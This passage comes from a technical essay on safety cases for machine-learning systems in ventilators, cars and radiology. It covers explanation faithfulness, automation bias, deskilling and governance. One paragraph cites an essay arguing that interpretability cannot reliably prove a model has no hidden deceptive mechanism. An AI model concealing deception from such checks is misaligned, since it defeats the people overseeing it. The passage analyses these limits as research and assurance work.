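Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The result estimates how the loss on the test case would change if training case z counted slightly more. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients whose extubation had failed, and more of the influential cases in this group were harmful than helpful. The team left the whole group out of the training data. One test patient is weak evidence for that decision. The decision also needs a separate check on patients like those excluded, because they are the ones a premature recommendation would hurt.

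Second, they measured feature importance with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on a real input with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference among the features. Averaged over the dataset, the most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the inhaled air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians and published weaning guidance supported this ranking. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Age could still matter for some patients, because if the averages include plus and minus signs, a feature that raises some patients' scores and lowers others' can average out to near zero. The reference input was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature, and a different reference could change the ranking.

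Third, they generated counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman whom the network scored at 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The software found three altered versions of her record that scored below 0.5, each with at least five features changed. Jia and colleagues read this as a sign of robustness for this patient. But the software looks for changes that are varied and plausible as well as small, so its failure to find a smaller change does not show that none exists. All three versions included a completed breathing trial, which alone may account for much of the drop in score.

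The team then put the results into a safety argument in GSN. The explanations support three of its claims.

| Claim | Evidence from explanations | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential instances | Support for the other training choices |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | Feature importance, compared with clinical knowledge | Evidence that the averages hold for individual patients |
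| The model is robust | Counterfactuals | Results for more than one patient |

Explanations do little to support other claims, which cover the data, the correctness of the software and the network's measured performance. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety alone, and that a hospital would often need clinical trials as well. They note that explanation methods describe what a model does without justifying it, so a clinician still has to decide whether the model is right. They also found no agreed way to tell a good explanation method from a bad one.

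McDermid and colleagues give the best argument for including explanations in an assurance case. They compared two networks trained for the same ventilator task. The first was right in 86.5% of cases and the second in 87.1%, so the test results gave little reason to prefer either. DeepLIFT showed that the second network gave more weight to age and gender, while the first gave more weight to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. An assessor with only the accuracy figures would not have known to ask about this difference. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is unbiased, because a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women differently through other features.

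### Ward and Habli's argument pattern

Ward and Habli provide a reusable GSN pattern for the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer has to support three claims beneath that one.

- **Right method:** the method gives the type of explanation people need, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
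- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same two stages, so they can check the map for tissues the first network has misidentified. Ward and Habli call this a faithful account of the system's logic because the map is part of the system, not a later reconstruction. The account is faithful only at the level of the two stages, so if the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can see that the second network made the mistake but not why.

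The pattern is useful because it requires developers to state who needs an explanation and for what purpose. Even a technically excellent method fails to satisfy the pattern if its results never reach the people who need them. But the pattern's top claim is about interpretability, and a safety case needs a claim about harm.

### Four premises between "explainable" and "safe"

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue for connecting the two. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and compare explanations to a structural inspection. If engineers can see that a model relies on physically meaningful features, they argue, it is more likely to work in conditions nobody has tested. Spelled out, the inference from "explainable" to "safe" needs four premises:

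1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes.
2. A person can judge from the explanation whether the model's reasoning is sound.
3. If the reasoning is sound in the cases people examined, it is sound in the others.
4. A model that behaves in this way meets the safety requirement.

A developer has to support all four, because the conclusion does not follow if any one is false.

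### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until the classifier had lost everything it had learned. A map of why the model recognised a bird should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed.

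In a second test, the researchers trained models on images with shuffled labels. These models could only memorise the labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps.

The tests are easy to run but not definitive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct object and gave different maps for a random model. A developer therefore has to run such checks on the actual model and data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to the type of model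 that SMIRK uses. A pass shows that the map depends on the model, but the map may still describe the model incorrectly.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three standard measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are comprehensiveness, which is how far the score falls when the features in the explanation are removed, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those features remain. A faithful explanation should produce a large fall on the first and a small one on the second. The invented patient with a score of 80 shows how the two can conflict. Suppose one explanation attributes her score to the breathing trial and another to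 her low oxygen need.

| Explanation | Fall when that fact is removed | Fall when only that fact remains |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the trial | 40 (80 to 40) | 70 (80 to 10) |
| Needs little oxygen | 10 (80 to 70) | 60 (80 to 20) |

By comprehensiveness, the trial is the more faithful explanation. By sufficiency, it is the oxygen, because the trial is worth nothing without alertness.

Their other measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change the importance values predict and the change that occurs. The Shapley values predict that the score would fall by 40 if the patient were not alert, but it falls by 60. When none of the three facts holds, the values predict the fall exactly. The result therefore depends on which changes the tester tries. Some evaluators check that the importance values add up to the change in the output, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution*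 (2026) points out, methods designed to satisfy that condition pass trivially.

Such conflicts also occur with real models. In one comparison in *DeepFaith* (2025), plain gradients did better than a version of SHAP on infidelity (0.004 against 0.038, where lower is better) but had a much worse average rank over ten measures (13.2 against 4.2). Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation must determine the choice of measure. If a developer claims that a model ignores ethnicity, for example, the relevant test is whether changing the recorded ethnicity changes the output.

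If a tester blanks out part of a road scene, the detector receives a kind of image it was not trained on, and its response may reveal little about how it handles real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a defined set of changes within a stated tolerance and the model's training prepared it for those changes. Few existing safety-critical models were trained for such changes, so most developers would have to retrain their models or choose more natural changes.

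*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's importance values for 116 internal language-model features with the effects of altering those features directly. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, and close to zero for whether it pushed the output up or down. The result may not apply to a model with 25 clinical measurements, but it shows why a developer should measure faithfulness rather than assume it.

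A language model can also explain its answer by writing out its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, the figure was 88% on mathematics problems. An unnecessary sentence may still be accurate, because the model may have had two ways to reach the same answer. Still, a car maker could not treat a driving model's written reasons as a record of why it braked.

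### Can a person judge the reasoning?

A faithful explanation can still leave a reviewer unable to tell good reasoning from bad. A saliency map shows which pixels were important to the model's output, but not which features in those pixels the model relied on. If the map for an image from the packing hall camera highlights a worker, the model may be responding to the shape of a person or to orange cloth against a grey wall. A reviewer would probably approve the map in either case.

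Adebayo and colleagues found a similar danger with integrated gradients. The outline of the bird stayed visible after they randomised several layers, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original. They warn that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a model trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Ward and Habli cite research showing that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead, partly because quite different explanations can fit the same model equally well.

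Reviewers can judge an explanation better when they have an independent standard to compare it with. Vinuesa and colleagues suggest conservation laws and other known physics, and the ventilator team had a clinical checklist. But machine learning is most useful where no such standard is complete. If the ventilator model had relied heavily on a measurement that clinicians consider unimportant, that could have been a mistake or a discovery, and reviewers could not have told which from the explanation.

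There are practical obstacles too. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification. The experts reported that projects had failed because the intended audience could not understand the explanations, specialists had no time to study them, or nobody knew enough to say whether a correlation made sense.

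### Do the examined cases stand for the rest?

Reviewing local explanations is a form of sampling, so the rule of three applies. If 100 randomly chosen explanations all look sound, they support an upper limit of only about 3% on the rate of unsound reasoning, and only if the reviewer would have recognised every bad one. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 explanations, which would take 1,000 hours to review at two minutes each.

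Conventional testing needs fewer cases because engineers can group inputs that the software treats alike and test a few from each group. One expert interviewed by Fresz and colleagues pointed out that this grouping doesn't work for learned components, since nobody knows where the groups begin and end. A global explanation covers more cases, but because it is an average, it can hide a small group of patients for whom the model works differently.

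Understanding how the model works internally could solve this problem, because engineers could then predict its behaviour on inputs they had not tried. Mechanistic interpretability seeks this understanding by reverse-engineering the calculations inside a network. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour, but it is hard to know when they have found the right one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks so small that researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Two explanations that fit the examined inputs equally well may give different predictions for new ones.

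Two papers from 2026 offer guarantees about circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that small changes to an input can make a circuit stop matching the full model. It uses proof tools from neural network verification to find circuits that match throughout a defined range of inputs. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that the search would find the same circuit after a limited number of edits to its dataset. Both guarantees are useful, but neither covers a whole operating domain. The first is subject to the limits on network size and input range that affect all such proofs. The second concerns the circuit's stability, and a stable circuit could still contain a dangerous mistake.

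### Does sound reasoning meet the requirement?

A model can use the right factors and still be wrong too often. In the invented ventilator model, suppose someone lowers the threshold for removing the ventilator from 50 to 25. An alert patient who has not passed the breathing trial scores 30 or 40, so the model would recommend removing her ventilator. The importance values would stay the same because they explain the score, not the threshold, so a reviewer who saw only those values would find nothing wrong.

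Safety requirements usually concern rates, times and distances, which explanations do not measure. The real ventilator model has to give its prediction at the right time, and a sensible ranking of features does not show whether the prediction is an hour late. SMIRK correctly detected the woman running towards the car as soon as detection was possible, but the car still hit her. Conversely, a model could meet its requirement by means that no reviewer would have chosen.

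*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, calls the assumption that understanding a model leads directly to making it safer "largely untested". It asks whether engineers could do the same safety tasks just as well without looking inside the model. A developer could test this for a particular system by giving two teams the same faulty model, providing explanations to only one team, and comparing how many faults each team finds.

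### Models that people can read

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. According to Jia and colleagues, she reasons that any explanation produced after the fact must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data are meaningful measurements rather than raw pixels.

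A reader can check the invented model directly from its formula. A patient who is not alert can score at most 20, an alert patient who has not passed the trial can score at most 40, and an alert patient who has passed scores at least 70. The model therefore recommends removing the ventilator for alert patients who have passed the trial and for nobody else. This conclusion covers every possible input, so it establishes the first three premises without sampling or special software. The fourth premise still needs evidence from patients, because the formula cannot show how many alert patients who pass the trial will be able to breathe unaided.

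McDermid and colleagues reply that readable models are often less powerful, and that the developer has to weigh performance against explainability. In the study by Jia and colleagues, logistic regression would have reduced the ranking score from 0.923 to 0.827. If that gap is real, the readable model would make more of the mistakes that harm patients. But the gap is uncertain, because a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.748, below the 0.808 of a single tree. That is unusual and suggests that the team tuned the alternatives less carefully than the convolutional network. A fair test would involve tuning the readable models just as carefully before rejecting them. Jia and colleagues agree that a readable model should win if performance is similar.

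Developers have fewer interpretable models to choose from when the inputs are images. Delseny and colleagues note that linear models are easy to interpret but perform poorly on complex problems with many inputs, such as those from a camera. A developer can still make part of the system readable, as in the eye-disease example, or use a readable rule to check the output of an opaque model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt to extend the approach to language models by building the explanation into the training, though people must still be able to follow the result at that scale.

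### Finding faults and ruling them out

Explanations are better at revealing faults than at showing that there are none. Suppose a saliency map suggests that a tumour detector relies on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. The developer can cover the label and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the model does rely on the label, whether or not the map was faithful in other respects. An unreliable method can therefore still be worth using, since a false alarm takes only some of the developer's time. A map that shows nothing suspicious can't be checked in this way, because it gives the developer no specific fault to test for.

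Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the same point about hidden deception in advanced models in his 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Researchers can gather evidence for or against a specific hypothesis, but it seems incredibly hard to him to prove rigorously that a network contains no mechanism for deception, because they may have missed it. The same problem applies to a camera that may have an unknown weakness in detecting grey overalls.

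This suggests a more modest role for explanations in the safety case. Lee and colleagues describe an argument in which the developer reports a failure, tests competing hypotheses about its cause, applies a remedy and shows that the hazard has gone. Explanations help with the hypotheses, but new tests have to confirm the remedy. In the ventilator study, the influential instances pointed to a group of patients whose records might mislead the network. A complete argument would also include the error rates of both networks on a large set of new patients.

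### What certification experts expect

Most of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed between January and March 2024 took this view. They valued explanations for finding errors and bias, checking that a model was plausible and understanding the data. Some saw almost no role for explanations in certification, because explanations of complex models are neither robust nor complete. Others wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. All 15 came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so the results are better evidence of the range of informed opinion than of how common each view is.

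In practice, the experts often used SHAP because it was free and easy to run, although they knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability. Some also rejected the idea that explanations make users trust a model, because users who cannot understand the model usually cannot understand the explanation method either.

Two of the experts asked who would check the explanation itself. They said that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form the standards require, and assume that its content is correct. An explanation can be unintentionally wrong, and a dishonest manufacturer could produce almost any explanation it liked. Fresz and colleagues see two options. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which current methods hardly allow, or certifiers could examine how the explanations were produced, which would require expertise in both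 machine learning and explanation methods.

An assessor could start with tests described above, such as randomising the model's parameters to see whether the explanations change, or altering a feature that the manufacturer says is irrelevant to see whether the outputs change. Either test would require access to the model as well as the manufacturer's report.

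## Human oversight as a safety claim

Many safety cases rely on a person, such as the driver of a car with SMIRK or the clinician who makes the final diagnosis with the prostate cancer system. The claim that this person will catch the model's errors can be false, so it needs its own evidence. That evidence has to come from people working with the model in realistic conditions and cover the errors the model actually makes.

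### Five conditions for catching an error

The person overseeing the model has to notice the error and have time to act, information that does not come from the model, the skill to judge it, and the authority and freedom to overrule the model.

| Condition | How it can fail | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | A radiologist looks less carefully at an image the software has left unmarked. | Share of known model errors that people catch during ordinary work |
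| Has time | A driver looks up two seconds too late. | Reaction times, including those of distracted drivers |
| Has independent information | A technician checks that the robot cell is empty on a screen showing only what the camera sees. | An account of what she can see without the camera |
| Has the skill | A doctor who has used detection software for months finds less without it. | Regular tests without the software |
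| Has authority and freedom | An operator may stop the line but expects a reprimand for doing so. | Records of past stops and how managers responded |

SMIRK is an example of how little time a driver can have to react. Its pedestrian detection starts four seconds before a collision, when a car at 70 km/h is about 78 metres away. Suppose the pedestrian is standing still, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and needs 27 metres to brake. A driver who is watching the road stops about 22 metres short of the pedestrian, but one who looks away for the first two seconds starts braking only 10 metres away and hits him.

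Habli and colleagues point out that freedom to overrule an AI system depends on workplace culture as well as the job description. The law can add to the pressure. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) notes that a doctor may be liable for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice.

A weakness in any condition lowers the share of errors the person catches. If each of the five conditions holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, she catches 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the errors.

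### What a second look adds

Suppose a model misses 5% of cancers and a radiologist reviews every image. If she catches 90% of the model's misses, 0.5% of cancers go undetected (5% × 0.10). If she catches only 30%, 3.5% go undetected (5% × 0.70), seven times as many.

It is tempting to test the radiologist by herself, find that she detects 90% of all cancers, and use that figure. But the calculation needs her detection rate for the cancers the model misses, which may be much lower. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 cancers are hard to see:

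| | 100 hard cancers | 900 easy cancers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 42 | 8 | 50 (5%) |
| Radiologist misses when working alone | 82 | 18 | 100 (10%) |
| Both miss | about 34 | fewer than 1 | about 35 (3.5%) |

The last row assumes that the radiologist and the model miss cancers independently within each column. Even so, the radiologist catches only about 31% of the model's misses, because most of them are hard cancers.

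The failure rates of the model and the person checking it are not independent, partly because some images are hard for both and partly because the model's output can change how the person looks at the image. A runtime monitor avoids this second problem because its checks do not become less strict when the component seems confident.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports figures for a system in which AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. In 1,760 readings, the radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had correctly marked the other 13, and the radiologists dismissed its findings. A safety case should therefore count the errors that human overrides introduce as well as those they correct.

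### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. They received suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

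| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it does not show how often this happens in a clinic. The review also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

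Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, using a commercial AI product. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often.

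In the calculation above, a model that misses 5% of cancers would leave 1.5% undetected at the unaided rate and 3.1% at the assisted rate. A developer who tested the readers without AI would underestimate the remaining misses by about half. The figures are uncertain because the study was small and the test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls it a pilot study and reports that the researchers urged caution.

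Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. These results differ from Dratsch and colleagues', possibly because an expert can check a marked blood vessel directly, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category does not show where to look. Sánchez proposes a similar hypothesis, that advice helps most when people can check it with little effort, but notes that nobody has tested it.

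Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

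### Skill after routine use

People can catch errors, or take over when the software is unavailable, only if they keep their own skills. Losing those skills by relying on a machine is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

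The study was observational, and although the researchers adjusted for several differences between the patients before and after, others may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas (the most worrying growths) found per procedure hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, so the study does not show that the doctors missed more of them.

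*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
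| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase, after the software was removed, were 0.93 times the odds in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69 is outside that interval, so a loss that large is unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, although a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

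Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because any loss of skill fades once doctors stop using the software. The Polish doctors were still using it for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If this explanation is right, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose software fails for an afternoon. The studies also measured different things, and the Norwegian figures would not show a fall in the detection of very small growths.

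### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation might help people recognise wrong advice, or it might make all advice more persuasive. Researchers can tell these effects apart by measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations improved decisions overall, but a safety case that relies on people to catch errors depends on how often they overrule wrong advice, which did not improve.

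Two studies of clinicians found little or no benefit from adding explanations to AI predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received advice from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, not a significant difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement.

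AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more favourable result from Milan, where six radiologists read 200 mammograms in an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, they followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of cases. With heatmaps showing which areas the AI had relied on, they did so in 17.8%.

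That is a large improvement, but practice may explain part of it, because the radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms. The researchers also created the errors themselves. If they changed the recommendation but not the heatmap, the heatmap still came from the model's original reading and could have revealed the mismatch. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation. A developer claiming that explanations help people catch errors should therefore test the explanations on the model's own errors.

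### Testing radiologists and AI together

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers.

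| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier report on the trial that Sánchez reviews. Sánchez also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

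Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not make them more common. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was just below that limit, so the result passed, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

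Testing the AI alone could show how many cancers it misses, but not how many of those the radiologists also miss. Interval cancers include those that both missed, so counting them measures their combined performance without assuming that they fail independently. The trial's results also reflect any automation bias in everyday screening, where AI errors arise at their natural rate and radiologists' decisions affect real patients.

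How well a person and a model perform together can be hard to predict from testing each separately. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases by itself. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. Current models are far stronger, but a higher model score would still not show how much the model improves doctors' decisions.

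An AI can improve overall results even when it causes automation bias. Suppose an AI marks 85 of 100 cancers. Working alone, a radiologist would find 63 of those 85 and 11 of the other 15, or 74 in total. With the AI, she finds 76 of the marked cancers and 6 of the unmarked ones, or 82 in total. She finds more cancers overall but fewer of those the AI misses. A hospital could use the higher total to argue that the AI improves screening, but it could not claim that radiologists reliably catch what the AI misses.

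In the trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers, called overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity without helping the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also tested one AI system in one country's screening programme, so a hospital with different software or a different division of work would need to show that the result still applies.

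### Designing the reviewer's job

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* divides the main remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. A common example of the first is asking for a person's own judgement before showing the AI's advice.

The evidence that this order helps is weak. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's advice first followed wrong recommendations in 36.1% of cases. When they rated the mammogram first, they still changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The two rates measure slightly different things, but they give little reason to expect a large benefit. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers still recommend an unaided first reading, with a record of the radiologist's impression.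 A hospital could later use that record to check whether the changes radiologists made after seeing the advice were improvements.

Another option is to show how confident the AI is. Dratsch proposed this untested remedy in a statement reprinted by Imaging Technology News (2023). The English study offers a hint that it can work. Its software displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, and readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 21% unaided, possibly because low scores reassured them. However, these scores cannot help readers notice cancers that the AI fails to mark.

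The software could miss fewer cancers by marking more places, but this takes up readers' time. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. At those rates, 200 mammograms would take 83 minutes with no marks and 113 minutes with four or more marks each. The researchers recommend that developers reduce missed cancers without adding marks. Lowering an existing model's threshold usually adds marks, so developers may need a better model.

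People need time to oversee AI, so their workload has to be limited. An editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's report on the Jabbour experiment warns that time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias. The Swedish trial shows that screening can remain effective with much less reading, but it introduced AI and reduced the workload at the same time, so it cannot show what limit a hospital should set. To set one, the hospital would have to measure how the share of errors its own staff catch changes as they read more images per hour.

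Training has not removed the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it does mean that completing the course is poor evidence that a doctor will catch a model's errors.

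A hospital could get more direct evidence by mixing past cases that the model got wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work. If she caught 90 of 100 such errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from about 82% to 95%. The hospital should choose errors typical of the current model and repeat the exercise after an update that changes the kinds of errors the model makes.

Sánchez also proposes regularly assessing how staff perform without AI and recording how often they overrule it. Both checks would themselves need testing. The overrule record is hard to interpret because staff who almost never overrule a model may be accepting its output uncritically, or the model may be very accurate.

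Individual reviewers can barely see some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to measure how often the model failed across the hospital.

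## Governance and accountability over the system's life

Someone with access to all of a hospital's records must measure how often a model such as the sepsis model fails, and someone must have the power to switch it off. The safety case has to name these people, because its claims are reliable only while someone keeps checking them.

### Who decides, who answers and who pays

In an invented example, a hospital in England uses software that marks possible lung tumours on chest X-rays. The manufacturer releases an update that finds fewer small tumours than the old version. A radiologist with a long list of X-rays sees no mark on one of them and clears the patient, who has cancer.

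| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Power to approve, check and stop the system | The hospital's digital safety committee, which installed the update without asking for test results |
| Responsibility | Duty to carry out a task | The radiologist, for reading the X-ray; the manufacturer's engineers, for testing the update |
| Accountability | Duty to explain and answer for the outcome | The medical director, who accepted the software's remaining risk |
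| Legal liability | Duty to pay compensation or face a penalty | The hospital, which normally pays for its employees' negligence, and perhaps the manufacturer |

The medical director can delegate the monitoring, but she is still accountable for whether anyone did it. The radiologist may have to explain her mistake to her professional regulator, even though her employer pays the compensation. The committee could have prevented the harm more easily than either of them, by asking how the new version performed.

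### What the case should record

A safety case often has an entry for each of these duties that is too vague to use.

| Entry | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The radiology department | The medical director, who keeps the case up to date and can suspend the software |
| Residual risk | Accepted by management | Up to 2% of cancers visible on X-ray go unreported; the medical director accepted this for version 4.1 |
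| Independent assessor | A colleague of the developers | An outside engineer who has the test data and whose objections stay in the case |
| Supplier's duties | Provides support | Gives 30 days' notice of each new version, with results for each type of X-ray machine |
| Incident reporting | Staff report problems | Radiologists report a suspected miss within a day, and a named officer informs the manufacturer and, if necessary, the regulator |
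| Withdrawal | If the software becomes unsafe | Switch off if it misses 16 or more of 200 confirmed cancers, or if the monitoring figures are a month late |

Whoever accepts the residual risk must be able to refuse it. A signature from a project manager with a launch deadline is poor evidence that anyone weighed the risk. The assessor should report to someone other than the project's leader and should choose some of the tests. The assessor's agreement supports the assurance case, but the medical director remains accountable for the decision to accept the risk.

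The hospital should agree on the conditions for withdrawal before it starts using the software. Once it has reduced the number of radiologists, switching the software off becomes expensive, and managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The assurance case therefore also needs a plan for reading the X-rays without the software.

### Manufacturers and hospitals in the English health service

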